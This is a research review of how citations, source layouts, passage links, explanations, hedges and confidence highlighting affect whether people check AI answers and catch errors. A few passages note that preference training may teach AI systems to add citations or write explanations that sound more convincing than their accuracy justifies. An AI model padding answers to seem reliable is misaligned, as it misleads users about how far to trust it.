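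Researchers who judge answers in their own field are harder to impress. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific papers, found that these researchers preferred relevant citations attached to the right claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 SciArena votes from 102 researchers, controlling for length and content. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while drawing on a wider range of sources made it 1.8 points more likely. In a smaller collection of 169 votes, answers lost about 10 points when the citation numbers in the text did not match the reference list.

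These voters knew the subject and could open the sources, so it's unclear which of the two made the difference. An academic task isn't enough by itself. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that when people voted on AI-written literature reviews, the number of citations almost decided some comparisons, even when the answer discussed each paper only briefly.

Developers use such preferences to train and rank AI systems, so if voters reward the number of citations, training may produce more of them without better support. Replacing voters with AI judges may not solve the problem. Hou and colleagues tested four AI judges that could not open the sources, and none clearly penalised mismatched references as people had.

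A long list of sources can also make an answer look better researched than it is. On the Chinese platforms that Zhen and colleagues studied, nearly 40% of listed sources did not appear in the text of the answer. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that when research agents searched more, their factual accuracy fell while surface measures of their citations stayed about the same.

### Whether a few careful readers are enough

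Citations may be useful even if most people ignore them. A minority of readers, along with journalists, researchers or software, may use them to find errors, which gives companies a reason to fix those errors.

A minority of readers do look at citations. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 42% of the people who saw citations hovered over at least one, although Pew found that people clicked a source in an AI Overview in only about 1% of visits. There is less evidence that these readers find errors. Those who hovered and saw a random address did not become less trusting afterwards, and Li and Aral found no sign that anyone noticed the bad links. The best evidence that careful readers notice faults comes from the researchers who penalised mismatched references, but their task was to judge the answers.

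Even a reader who finds an error in a chat answer may not help anyone else. A correction to a newspaper article reaches later readers, but a chat answer is usually private, and the next person to ask may get different wording and sources.

The case that citations help third parties check answers is stronger. The 2026 audits could test answers against their sources only because the systems had named those sources. Part of this checking is easy to automate. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) checks whether cited web addresses exist. But in *OpenBioRQ*, almost all the citations were real and about one in six still led to the wrong paper, an error that software can catch only by reading the source.

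A cited source may also be AI-written. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that all four AI search engines it examined cited some AI-written pages. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a detector labelled about 16% of the readable pages in that audit as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, so the true share is uncertain. A reader who checks one AI-written text against another may find the same error in both.

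Auditors also can't check a statement against its source when the answer doesn't name one. In the health audit by Agnoli and colleagues, 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without a citation. Overviews with no citations at all were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). But many of the questions were longer than a normal search. Among questions of 44 words or fewer, 5.8% of Overviews had no citations, and the link with risk was weaker.

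## How the display of sources affects their use

Citations are easier to check when the interface shows what each source contains and where the relevant text is. Designers have tried several ways of doing this, and experiments have measured outcomes ranging from cursor movements to the errors people find.

### The main layouts

Most AI answers mark their sources with small numbers, site names or icons in the text. These markers reveal little about a source's content, so many systems add source cards with the page's title, its site and a short extract. The cards may appear in a hover preview when the cursor rests on a marker, in a collapsible list that opens with a click, in a list at the end of the answer, or in a sidebar. In an aligned sidebar, each card sits level with the sentence that cites it and moves as the reader scrolls.

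Ouyang and Narechania found inline source markers in all nine chat systems they examined in July 2025. Seven systems also responded to hovering, six had a sidebar and five put references at the end. In their test with 12 students, hover and click rates stayed below 25% on every system. The test had too few participants to rank the designs, and it can't isolate the effect of layout because the systems also differed in the quality and number of their references.

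*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) used the same AI model throughout and changed only the layout. It classifies layouts by whether the details of a source are visible without any action and how close those details are to the claim.

| | Details far from the claim | Details near the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden until the reader acts | Collapsible list | Hover preview |
| Always visible | List at the end | Aligned sidebar |

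### Hovers, clicks and agreement

In He and Liu's experiment, 394 US adults had at least four exchanges with a chatbot that searched the web, then wrote a short essay on universal health care, social media regulation or the editing of genes that children inherit. Each person saw one of the four layouts or a version without sources.

People hovered over source cards an average of 26.7 times with a list at the end and 24.0 times with a sidebar, compared with 5.2 times with hover previews and 3.8 with a collapsible list. They rarely clicked, averaging from 0.32 clicks per person with hover previews to 0.85 with a collapsible list, and most people opened no source.

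Many of the extra hovers were probably accidental, because cards that are always visible take up a lot of the screen. He and Liu counted each continuous hover once and mention no minimum duration.

The layout with the fewest hovers had the most clicks. People who could not see a source's details had more reason to open it, while a hover preview may have satisfied other readers' curiosity. A preview saves time if its extract contains the evidence, but otherwise the reader learns only that a plausible source exists.

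The sidebar was also associated with a larger increase in agreement with the statement under discussion, such as that the US government should provide universal health care. For a conversation with no citations, the estimated effect was 1.89 on the statistical model's scale, compared with the version without sources. The estimate falls by 0.06 with each citation, although that decrease could be due to chance. People in He and Liu's next experiment, which used the same AI model, saw about 26 citations each, which would reduce the estimate to about 0.3. The statistical model also adjusts for how often people hovered and clicked, which the layout itself affects. The result is therefore weak evidence that sidebars make answers more persuasive.

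### When people had to cite sources

He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, tested the same four layouts on 372 people, this time without a group that saw no sources. In this separate experiment, participants had different demographics, were paid more ($4 instead of $3), took longer (a median of 22.9 minutes instead of 17.8) and had to cite at least four sources in their essays. Both studies recruited through Prolific, and neither paper mentions excluding people who had taken part in the other study, so a few people may have been in both.

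| Average per person | Collapsible list | Hover preview | List at the end | Aligned sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers over cards | 5.5 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| Hovers over inline markers | 18.2 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Visits to a source | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Total time reading sources | 69 s | 23 s | 41 s | 52 s |
| Citations in the essay | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The difference in hovers is smaller when the inline markers are included. Adding the two rows gives about 41 hovers for the sidebar, 36 for the list at the end, 24 for the collapsible list and 23 for hover previews. Some of these hovers were part of writing the essay, because participants could cite a source by dragging its card or marker into the text.

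The collapsible list again led people to open the most sources. With hover previews, people cited more than five sources on average but made only 1.2 source visits, so they must have cited many pages they had not opened. A title and an extract were evidently enough for them to cite a page. The study does not show how often the pages supported what they wrote.

People turned from writing to sources more often when the sources were in a sidebar. After a writing action, people with a sidebar went straight to inspecting a source 52% of the time, compared with 32% for people with a collapsible list. They may have been checking a claim or looking for something to cite.

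#### Critical thinking in the essays

He and Liu had GPT-5.1 score the essays on six skills: combining sources, weighing evidence, answering counterarguments, relying on facts over opinions, drawing specific conclusions and avoiding fallacies. They rely on earlier research for the claim that such scores are as reliable as those of human experts. The scores measure how well someone argues, so an essay could score well even if it repeated a false statement from the chatbot.

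When the chatbot had shown few citations, essays written with the sidebar scored lower than those written with a collapsible list. As the number of citations grew, the sidebar essays caught up and then scored higher, while scores for the other layouts mostly stayed flat or fell. In the regression, sidebar essays score 0.36 points lower than collapsible-list essays with no citations and gain 0.02 points on them with each citation, so the two would be level at about 18 citations. Because the published figures are rounded, that point could be anywhere from about 14 to 24. At 26 citations, roughly the average, the sidebar essays would be ahead by about 0.16 points.

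He and Liu suggest that a sidebar works as an external memory, so people don't have to remember which claim came from which source. That is plausible, but they did not assign the number of citations at random. People who asked the chatbot more questions saw more citations, and they may have been more thorough to begin with. The experiment therefore can't show that adding citations to a sidebar would improve reasoning.

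In the first experiment, how much people felt they had learned followed a similar pattern. When there were few citations, people tended to feel they had learned less from versions with sources in a list at the end or in a sidebar than from the version without sources, but the gap closed as citations increased.

### Linking a phrase to its passage

A source card can take a reader to the right page, but the reader still has to find the relevant text. A passage link connects a phrase in the answer to the source text that is supposed to support it. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head built an early version for AI-written summaries of medical notes (*Traceable Text*, 2024).

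Their system used GPT-4 to summarise the note, then split the summary into small claims, and finally match each claim to a passage in the note. The interface placed the summary and the note side by side and coloured the claims light blue. When a reader hovered over a claim, the claim and its matching passage turned a deeper blue. Hovering over a passage also highlighted the matching claim. Because GPT-4 found the matches after writing the summary, a link shows related text, which may not be the text that produced the claim.

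One summary included the claim that a doctor had requested tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure. If the claim linked only to the whole note, a reader might have to read all of it to check the claim. The notes were typically about 300 words long, which takes more than a minute to read at 240 words a minute. A reader who searched for "blood pressure" instead could miss the relevant line, because it uses the medical term "hypertension".

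With a passage link, the reader hovers over the claim and sees the line about hypertension, which describes the condition as stable. The request for new test values is in the line above, which is about cholesterol. The claim and the linked line are both short, so the reader can easily compare them and see that they don't match. To be sure that the doctor requested no blood pressure tests, they would have to read the rest of the note.

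Kambhamettu and colleagues tested the links with 20 people, who answered questions about several notes and their summaries. Each question had five options, and people had to select every correct one. When the summary contained an error that affected the question, people answered correctly 70% of the time with the links (about 28 of 40 answers) and 12.5% of the time without them (about five of 40). They also answered faster with the links, taking 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. When experts had confirmed that the summaries were accurate, people answered correctly 90% of the time with the links and 75% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

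Participants were about as confident without the links as with them, even though they got most of the questions about faulty summaries wrong. So they might not have chosen to check. The researchers also wrote questions that required people to resolve disagreements between the summary and the note, which ordinary readers aren't prompted to do.

### Time saved and errors found

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested the use of passages from longer texts. Participants judged AI-written statements about three articles on threatened animals, and about 30% of the statements were wrong. One group of 54 had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the statement, and a third had an AI explanation instead.

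People with the paragraphs took 33 seconds per statement, compared with 46 seconds for people with the full article, and were about as accurate (83% versus 86%). They accepted fewer statements, though, so *To Believe or Not To Believe* describes them as slightly too sceptical. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that they rejected about 81% of the wrong statements and accepted 84% of the right ones, while people with the full article rejected 74% and accepted 91%. Someone who can't find support in three paragraphs may reject a statement that the rest of the article confirms.

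Other links made errors harder to catch. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students had up to two minutes to judge each AI answer to a maths or reading question. Some saw highlights linking facts in the question to the steps of the AI's reasoning that used those facts. These students decided faster and recognised more of the right answers than students without highlights (84% compared with 79%), but fewer of the wrong ones (55% compared with 72%).

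| Test | Time with links or passages | Time without | Success on errors with links or passages | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kambhamettu and colleagues | 1.8 min | 2.9 min | 70% | 12.5% |
| *To Believe or Not To Believe* | 33 s | 46 s | about 81% | about 74% |
| *HoT* | 47 s | 62 s | 55% | 72% |

The rows measure success differently, so comparisons are only useful within a row. People were faster every time but did not always find more errors, possibly because of what the links led to. A medical note or an article can contradict a false claim, but the highlights in *HoT* led back to facts in the question, which can all be correct even when the AI's reasoning is wrong. Clearly marking those facts may then make the answer look more reliable than it is.

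Taken at face value, the *HoT* results mean that highlights would improve people's overall accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of the answers were wrong. Half were wrong in the experiment, a much higher error rate than in many everyday uses of AI. But the small gain on right answers could easily be due to chance, and missing an error often does more harm than doubting a right answer.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) fits this explanation. Its interface let people hover over a claim about website data to see the analysis steps and results behind it. The chatbot sometimes made errors, and people with these links seemed to give its false claims lower accuracy ratings than people who saw computer code or no explanation did.

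#### Whether people open the passages

The CSIRO team left out data from articles where participants had opened too little of the evidence, so its results show how well passages work once people look at them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied whether people look at the evidence. They asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on eight claims or do more research. Each claim had two evidence passages in the same window, hidden until the participant clicked.

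According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this study, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three opened none. Warren and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which participants clicked on outside sources 22% to 28% of the time.

Keeping the evidence in the window probably helped, since participants didn't have to load and search another site. But the team did not test a version with outside links, and the task was fact-checking, with up to five minutes for each claim. The interface also left out source names so that familiar ones would not influence people. Some participants tried to work out how reliable the sources were anyway, which suggests that a passage should come with information about who wrote it.

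#### More detailed evidence displays

*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more elaborate display for answers based on scientific papers. Readers click on a sentence to split it into separate claims, then see how many excerpts support or contradict each one. They can open a paper at the relevant passage. If the passage relies on another study, they can often see excerpts from that study too.

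Fifteen students used this display for one claim and a chatbot loaded with the same papers for another, with ten minutes for each. They then rewrote each claim from memory to reflect the evidence. A grader who did not know which tool they had used gave the rewrites an average score of 4.00 after the display and 2.87 after the chatbot. With the display, the typical student opened 20 excerpts in the original papers, which shows that people will look at a lot of evidence when each look is quick and the task calls for it. Students also recalled 51% of the evidence after using the display and 17% after using the chatbot, but the team had picked the test items from the display, which gave it an advantage. The prototype is too slow to use in existing search tools.

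More detail about sources can also hinder users. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to edit AI-written text about Mars exploration using two interfaces. The simpler one showed the exact source text when they clicked a highlighted part of a chatbot's answer. The other also split the answers into claims, matched each to evidence, and marked unsupported claims and points the AI had left out.

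With the detailed version, average trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, and usability ratings fell too. The researchers using it kept about as much of the AI's text as before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that greater caution did not change what people did, and suggest that time pressure and the effort of learning the interface may explain this. But they measured how many words people changed, not how many errors they fixed, so someone who corrected one false number and nothing else would appear to have relied on the AI almost completely.

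### Where passage links fail

A passage link works best when the source states the claim in nearly the same words. Often the AI has changed or interpreted the text. Sarkar and colleagues distinguish several kinds of support, using the sentence "The cat sat on the mat" as a source:

| Kind of support | Question | Answer | What a reader has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | What did the cat sit on? | "The cat sat on the mat" | Whether the quotation is exact and in context |
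| Paraphrase | What did the cat sit on? | It sat on the mat | Whether the meaning is the same |
| Deduction | Is the cat able to sit? | Yes | Whether the conclusion follows |
| Deduction with an assumption | Did an animal sit on the mat? | Yes | Whether the unstated assumption, that a cat is an animal, is true |

Answers can rely on the same sentence in different ways and still have the same link to it, so readers can miss the assumptions behind an answer. For example, when Sarkar and colleagues asked four commercial AI systems about a fictional company's revenue, one gave the report's figure for "total revenue" as "revenue", which may not be what the person asking meant. They propose that interfaces label what kind of support a source gives, but have not yet tested whether readers would understand or use such labels.

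#### Paraphrase

A paraphrase can be hard for both software and readers to match to its source. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking references in scientific manuscripts, ranked the right passage in its top three for only 52% of citing sentences and in its top ten for 75%, but a reader is unlikely to go through ten passages for one sentence. *GenProve* (2026), which trained AI models to link each sentence to its source, found that the models sometimes linked to the wrong sentence in a source on the right topic. Readers could easily mistake such a link for support.

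When medical experts reviewed 159 links in *Traceable Text*, they judged 129 completely correct and 12 incorrect. In the other 18, the summary's meaning differed slightly from the note's. For example, one link connected "sore throat and cough" to "rhinopharyngitis", a condition that often but not always causes both. Patients who don't know a word like that need the summary most, but they are also the least able to judge whether the paraphrase is right.

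#### Claims that combine several passages

Sometimes no single passage supports a claim. In the CSIRO experiment, short answers such as a study's location were about equally easy to judge with the full article or with three paragraphs. For lists and summaries, people were somewhat more accurate with the full article, but the difference could be due to chance. They also accepted fewer of these answers with only the paragraphs.

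Showing more text is not a complete solution, because it gives the reader more to search. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) tried to find the smallest set of passages that would support an answer. Its eight test users generally preferred these passages to ordinary search results and said they contained the right amount of information 82% of the time. But one passage, which named a reporting officer under the heading "Use of force details", was too short to make clear whether he had used force.

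#### Support for only part of a claim

A source may support a weaker claim than the one in the answer. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) tests software for checking scientific citations. It classes a claim as partially supported if the claim goes further than its source but has no more serious error, and it treats this as a minor problem. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) sorts misleading citations into nine types because labeling them only "supported" or "refuted" hides differences between them.

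Highlighting a passage in a source can make it seem to fully support a claim that it supports only in part. *TASCopilot* (2026), an assistant for physicists that extracts values from papers, shows the exact quotation behind each value. Its developers treat the quotation as proof only that the text appears in the paper, and a person decides whether it supports the value.

Claims that go beyond their source can matter a great deal. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how authors cited a short medical letter from 1980 as evidence that opioids are not addictive. The letter reported that addiction was rare in medical patients with no history of it, but it was about drugs given in hospitals. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned the hospital setting, even though much opioid addiction comes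 from use at home.

If an AI answer claimed that patients rarely become addicted to opioids, a passage link could seem to confirm the claim by highlighting only the words about addiction being rare, and not the reference to hospitals earlier in the same sentence. Highlighting the whole sentence would show the reader that it refers to hospitals, and would add only a few seconds of reading.

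## Length, explanations and signs of confidence

Readers also judge an AI answer by how long it is, whether it gives reasons and how sure it sounds. In the rule p × r × L > c, these features mostly change p, the reader's estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong. A detailed, confident answer seems less likely to be wrong, even if it is no more accurate than a short one, so checking it seems less worthwhile. Length also raises c, because every extra claim takes time to check.

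### The time it takes to check a long answer

Suppose an AI system writes a report with 40 factual claims, each taking one minute to check. Checking them all takes 40 minutes, which costs $10 at $15 an hour. A busy reader might instead check five claims chosen at random. The table shows what that reader would miss, assuming that a check always exposes a false claim.

| False claims among the 40 | Chance that five checks find none | Average number left unfound |
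|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 76% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 57% | 3.5 |
| 8 | 31% | 7.0 |

If four of an answer's 40 claims are false (10%), a reader who checks five at random will probably find no errors. The reader may then feel reassured about the other 35 claims, even though they contain all four errors. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one error, the reader would have to check 17 claims.

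People can do better than this by first checking the claims that matter most or look odd, and then the rest if they find an error. A good confidence display would help by showing which claims to check first.

Very short answers have a different drawback, because they give the reader little to examine. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 critical thinking questions, each with GPT-5's reasoning and conclusion. The researchers had planted an error in the conclusion of seven answers and left the reasoning intact. Participants recognised about 54% of the medium-length wrong answers, 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones.

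These estimates are rough. The 95% interval for medium-length answers runs from 36% to 71%. There were only seven wrong answers, an average of two or three per length, so one easy question could have produced the peak at medium length. The longest answer had just 150 words, so the experiment provides little evidence about reports that take half an hour to check.

### What people infer from the text

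An AI system writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words, and researchers can use these probabilities to estimate how confident the system is in an answer. Readers normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this internal confidence with what people inferred from the wording. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read answers with the models' usual explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

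The researchers measured calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. They sorted the answers into bands by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share correct|

For example, suppose someone is 90% confident in half of the answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% confident in the other half, of which 50% are right. The error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.15.

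A person can be well calibrated and still not know which answers to check. For example, someone who gives every answer a 60% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated if 60% of them are right. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

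The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, while people scored about 0.6. People were also worse calibrated than the models, mainly because they were too confident on the multiple-choice questions. Part of that overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted to cover the full range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and people who expected the models' usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain people's poor discrimination. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were not clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

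In the second set of experiments, 179 people saw explanations of different lengths. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence, in about nine words. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in the briefest version. But discrimination, or how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference.

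Steyvers and colleagues suggest that one cause may be training on people's preferences, which favour longer, more detailed answers. The systems may therefore learn to write explanations that sound more convincing than their accuracy justifies.

### Explanations of right and wrong answers

An explanation could help readers spot a wrong answer by giving them reasoning to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) looked separately at how people respond to explanations of right answers and of wrong ones. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an AI answer, and half of these were wrong. The answers appeared alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three clickable sources, or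 with both.

| Version | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Had a follow-up question after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers probably sounded more plausible.

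Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but adding an explanation removed most of this protection against wrong answers. Explanations also left people with far fewer questions, even when the answer was wrong.

The sources were real and mostly accurate, which made this a favourable test, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. People opened sources slightly less often when there was an explanation, though that difference could be due to chance.

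Whether to include an explanation depends on how often the AI is right. With sources already on the page, adding an explanation raised the share of correct final answers by 6.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. On questions like these, an explanation would help overall if the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Most systems people use today are probably well above that on everyday questions. A company that counted only correct answers would keep the explanation, but its users would miss more of the AI's remaining errors.

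Some readers do test the reasoning. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions were accidental and occurred in only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

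An explanation can increase trust in an AI even if readers don't find the explanation especially trustworthy. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, AI-written explanations raised participants' trust in the AI, but participants trusted the explanations only about as much as other participants trusted the full article.

### Hedged wording

AI systems can also express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this in September 2023 with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. For one of these groups, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal version such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random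 which answers to hedge, so the hedging didn't show which ones were wrong.

People who saw unhedged answers got 63.9% of the questions right, compared with 72.8% for people who saw first-person hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9% right, but the difference between them and the unhedged group could be due to chance. People without the AI got 74.2% right.

Having access to the AI greatly reduced checking. People without it said they had searched the internet for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people who saw only unhedged answers. Hedges restored some of this searching. In the first-person group, people said they had searched for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. They did not open the AI's own links more often.

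Random hedges could improve accuracy only because the AI was wrong so often. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge raised the share of correct final answers by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. At those rates, random hedges would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the gain was 15.2 points and the loss 11.7, so the threshold would be about 57%.

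The first-person hedges may also have made people more careful in general. When an unhedged answer was wrong, people shown first-person hedges on other answers got the question right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. The group shown first-person hedges was also less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25), which could discourage a company from using such phrases.

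Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested many phrases in a trivia task and recorded how often people relied on the answer that followed. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". These figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. People in this task had little to go on except the phrase. The medical answers had a full paragraph and links after the hedge, which probably explains why expressing doubt had much less effect there.

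Cautious wording can make people rely on a system more. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave 51 gig drivers a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings. Drivers trusted the tool more when it showed a range of possible earnings, although the researchers had expected a range to reduce trust by making the tool's errors more visible. Drivers already know that earnings vary, so a range may have seemed more realistic than a single figure. More cautious wording, which began "On average, based on historical data", also made drivers more willing to rely on the tool, even when their trust was low.

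### Why a confidence signal has to follow the errors

Hedges placed at random make people more cautious about right and wrong answers alike. A signal can direct checking toward wrong answers only if it appears more often on them than on right ones. In the earlier example of a report with 40 claims, four of them false, suppose a display flags some claims and the reader checks only those.

| Display | Claims flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Errors missed | Chance that an unflagged claim is false |
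|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to errors | 10 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 10% |
| Follows errors weakly | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 6.7% |
| Follows errors well | 10 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 3.3% |
| Seldom flags anything | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5.3% |

If the flags are unrelated to errors, ten minutes of checking finds one error on average, the same as checking ten claims at random. The unflagged claims are just as likely to be false as before, but readers may assume they are safe to trust because they have no flag.

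A reader using a display whose flags track errors well finds three errors in the same ten minutes. Most of the flags are still false alarms, because only a tenth of the claims are false. A reader who checks several flagged claims and finds nothing wrong may start ignoring the flags. The display in the last row avoids false alarms but misses half of the errors. An AI system that is usually confident, even when wrong, would produce a display like that.

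Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if an AI's wording matched its internal confidence. Participants had seen explanations containing "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of how confident the model was. The researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to fit, such as "not sure" for a low-confidence answer. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had seen the usual explanations.

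This was a reanalysis of existing ratings, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that gave people matched wording throughout. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions also did not improve. Knowing which of the model's answers to doubt was of little use to them because they couldn't look anything up and had to rely on their own knowledge. Across these experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the rejected answer was right 39% of the time.

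Accurate confidence figures don't always stop people who trust an AI from accepting its wrong answers. In experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason, doctors with high trust were more likely to accept wrong diagnoses, even though each diagnosis came with a confidence percentage that matched how often the AI was right at that level.

### Colour-coded confidence

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a confidence signal can make people check AI answers. The researchers asked people to choose one SUV from each of several pairs for a delivery business that wanted the most cargo space for the vehicle's length. In the first experiment, run in spring 2023, 90 people made five choices using either ordinary search or a search tool based on GPT-3.5.

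People averaged 1.6 minutes per choice with the AI tool and 3.4 minutes with ordinary search. On the first four pairs of cars, they chose correctly about equally often (95% with AI and 92% without). The fifth pair included a car for which the AI tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task called for the space with the seats down. Only 47% of people with the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those with ordinary search. The two groups rated their results as equally reliable, so people with the AI tool were probably unaware of the error.

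Most people with the AI tool did no checking. On the fifth pair of cars, 30 of the 51 asked the tool a single question, and all 30 chose the car that matched its reply. The reply was wrong for 23 of them.

In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool based on GPT-3, an older model whose word probabilities the researchers could see. One group saw a measurement in red if the model had given that number a probability of 50% or less. A second group also saw the other measurements in green, and a third saw no colours. On the pair designed to mislead the AI, 26% of people who saw no colours chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours.

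The improvement came mainly from checking. Among people who first asked for the complete comparison, 15 of 31 with colours asked a useful follow-up question on the difficult pair, compared with five of 24 on the easy pair before it. Among those without colours, two of 19 did so on each pair.

The experiment made checking unusually easy. The researchers gave the AI the correct measurements in advance for everything except the first question about the difficult pair. Red therefore tended to mark real errors, and anyone who asked again would usually get the right figure. In everyday use, an AI system may repeat its mistake when asked again.

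#### Why other highlighting experiments disagree

Li and Aral found that uncertainty highlighting lowered trust in AI Overviews, but they did not test whether it helped people catch more errors. Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from measuring different outcomes. Spatharioti and colleagues also asked people to rate reliability, and the average was 3.8 out of 5 with red highlighting and 4.1 without colours, a difference that could be due to chance. Judged by those ratings alone, the highlighting would have looked useless or slightly harmful, but it doubled the share of correct choices on the difficult pair.

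*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* is harder to reconcile, because it measured accuracy too. Its 192 participants had AI answers to help them with eight difficult medical questions, and could search the web or open links. Half of the AI answers were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

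Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. People searched the web and used links less when they saw the diagram, perhaps because they felt the checking was already done. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The difference is most likely due to the accuracy of the signal. The team used the AI model's own estimates and did not select answers for which these were accurate. According to the paper, AI systems often remain overconfident when they are wrong. A model's word probabilities can also reflect its choice of words rather than its certainty about the facts. For example, it may assign similar probabilities to "illness" and "disease" while being certain of the diagnosis. This is less of a problem for a cargo measurement, because uncertainty about the number is usually uncertainty about the fact.

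An earlier experiment with programmers, which Spatharioti and colleagues cite, compared two ways of highlighting code on the same kind of task. Highlighting code that programmers were likely to edit worked better than highlighting code to which the model had given a low probability. This supports the idea that highlighting works better when it marks the parts likely to need correcting.

The task probably matters as well. Someone who sees a cargo measurement highlighted in red can ask for it again in a few seconds, but checking a doubtful medical claim may require reading several pages that a non-expert finds hard to judge. An experiment that varied only the accuracy of the highlighting, with the same questions and sources, could separate the two explanations.

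### Standing warnings

Many chat systems permanently display a notice that AI can make mistakes. The notice is the same for right and wrong answers, so at best it makes people more cautious about all of them. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of AI disclaimers that uses finance and medicine for comparison, points out that people repeatedly see the same text on many kinds of answers. They may stop noticing it, even when an error would have serious consequences.

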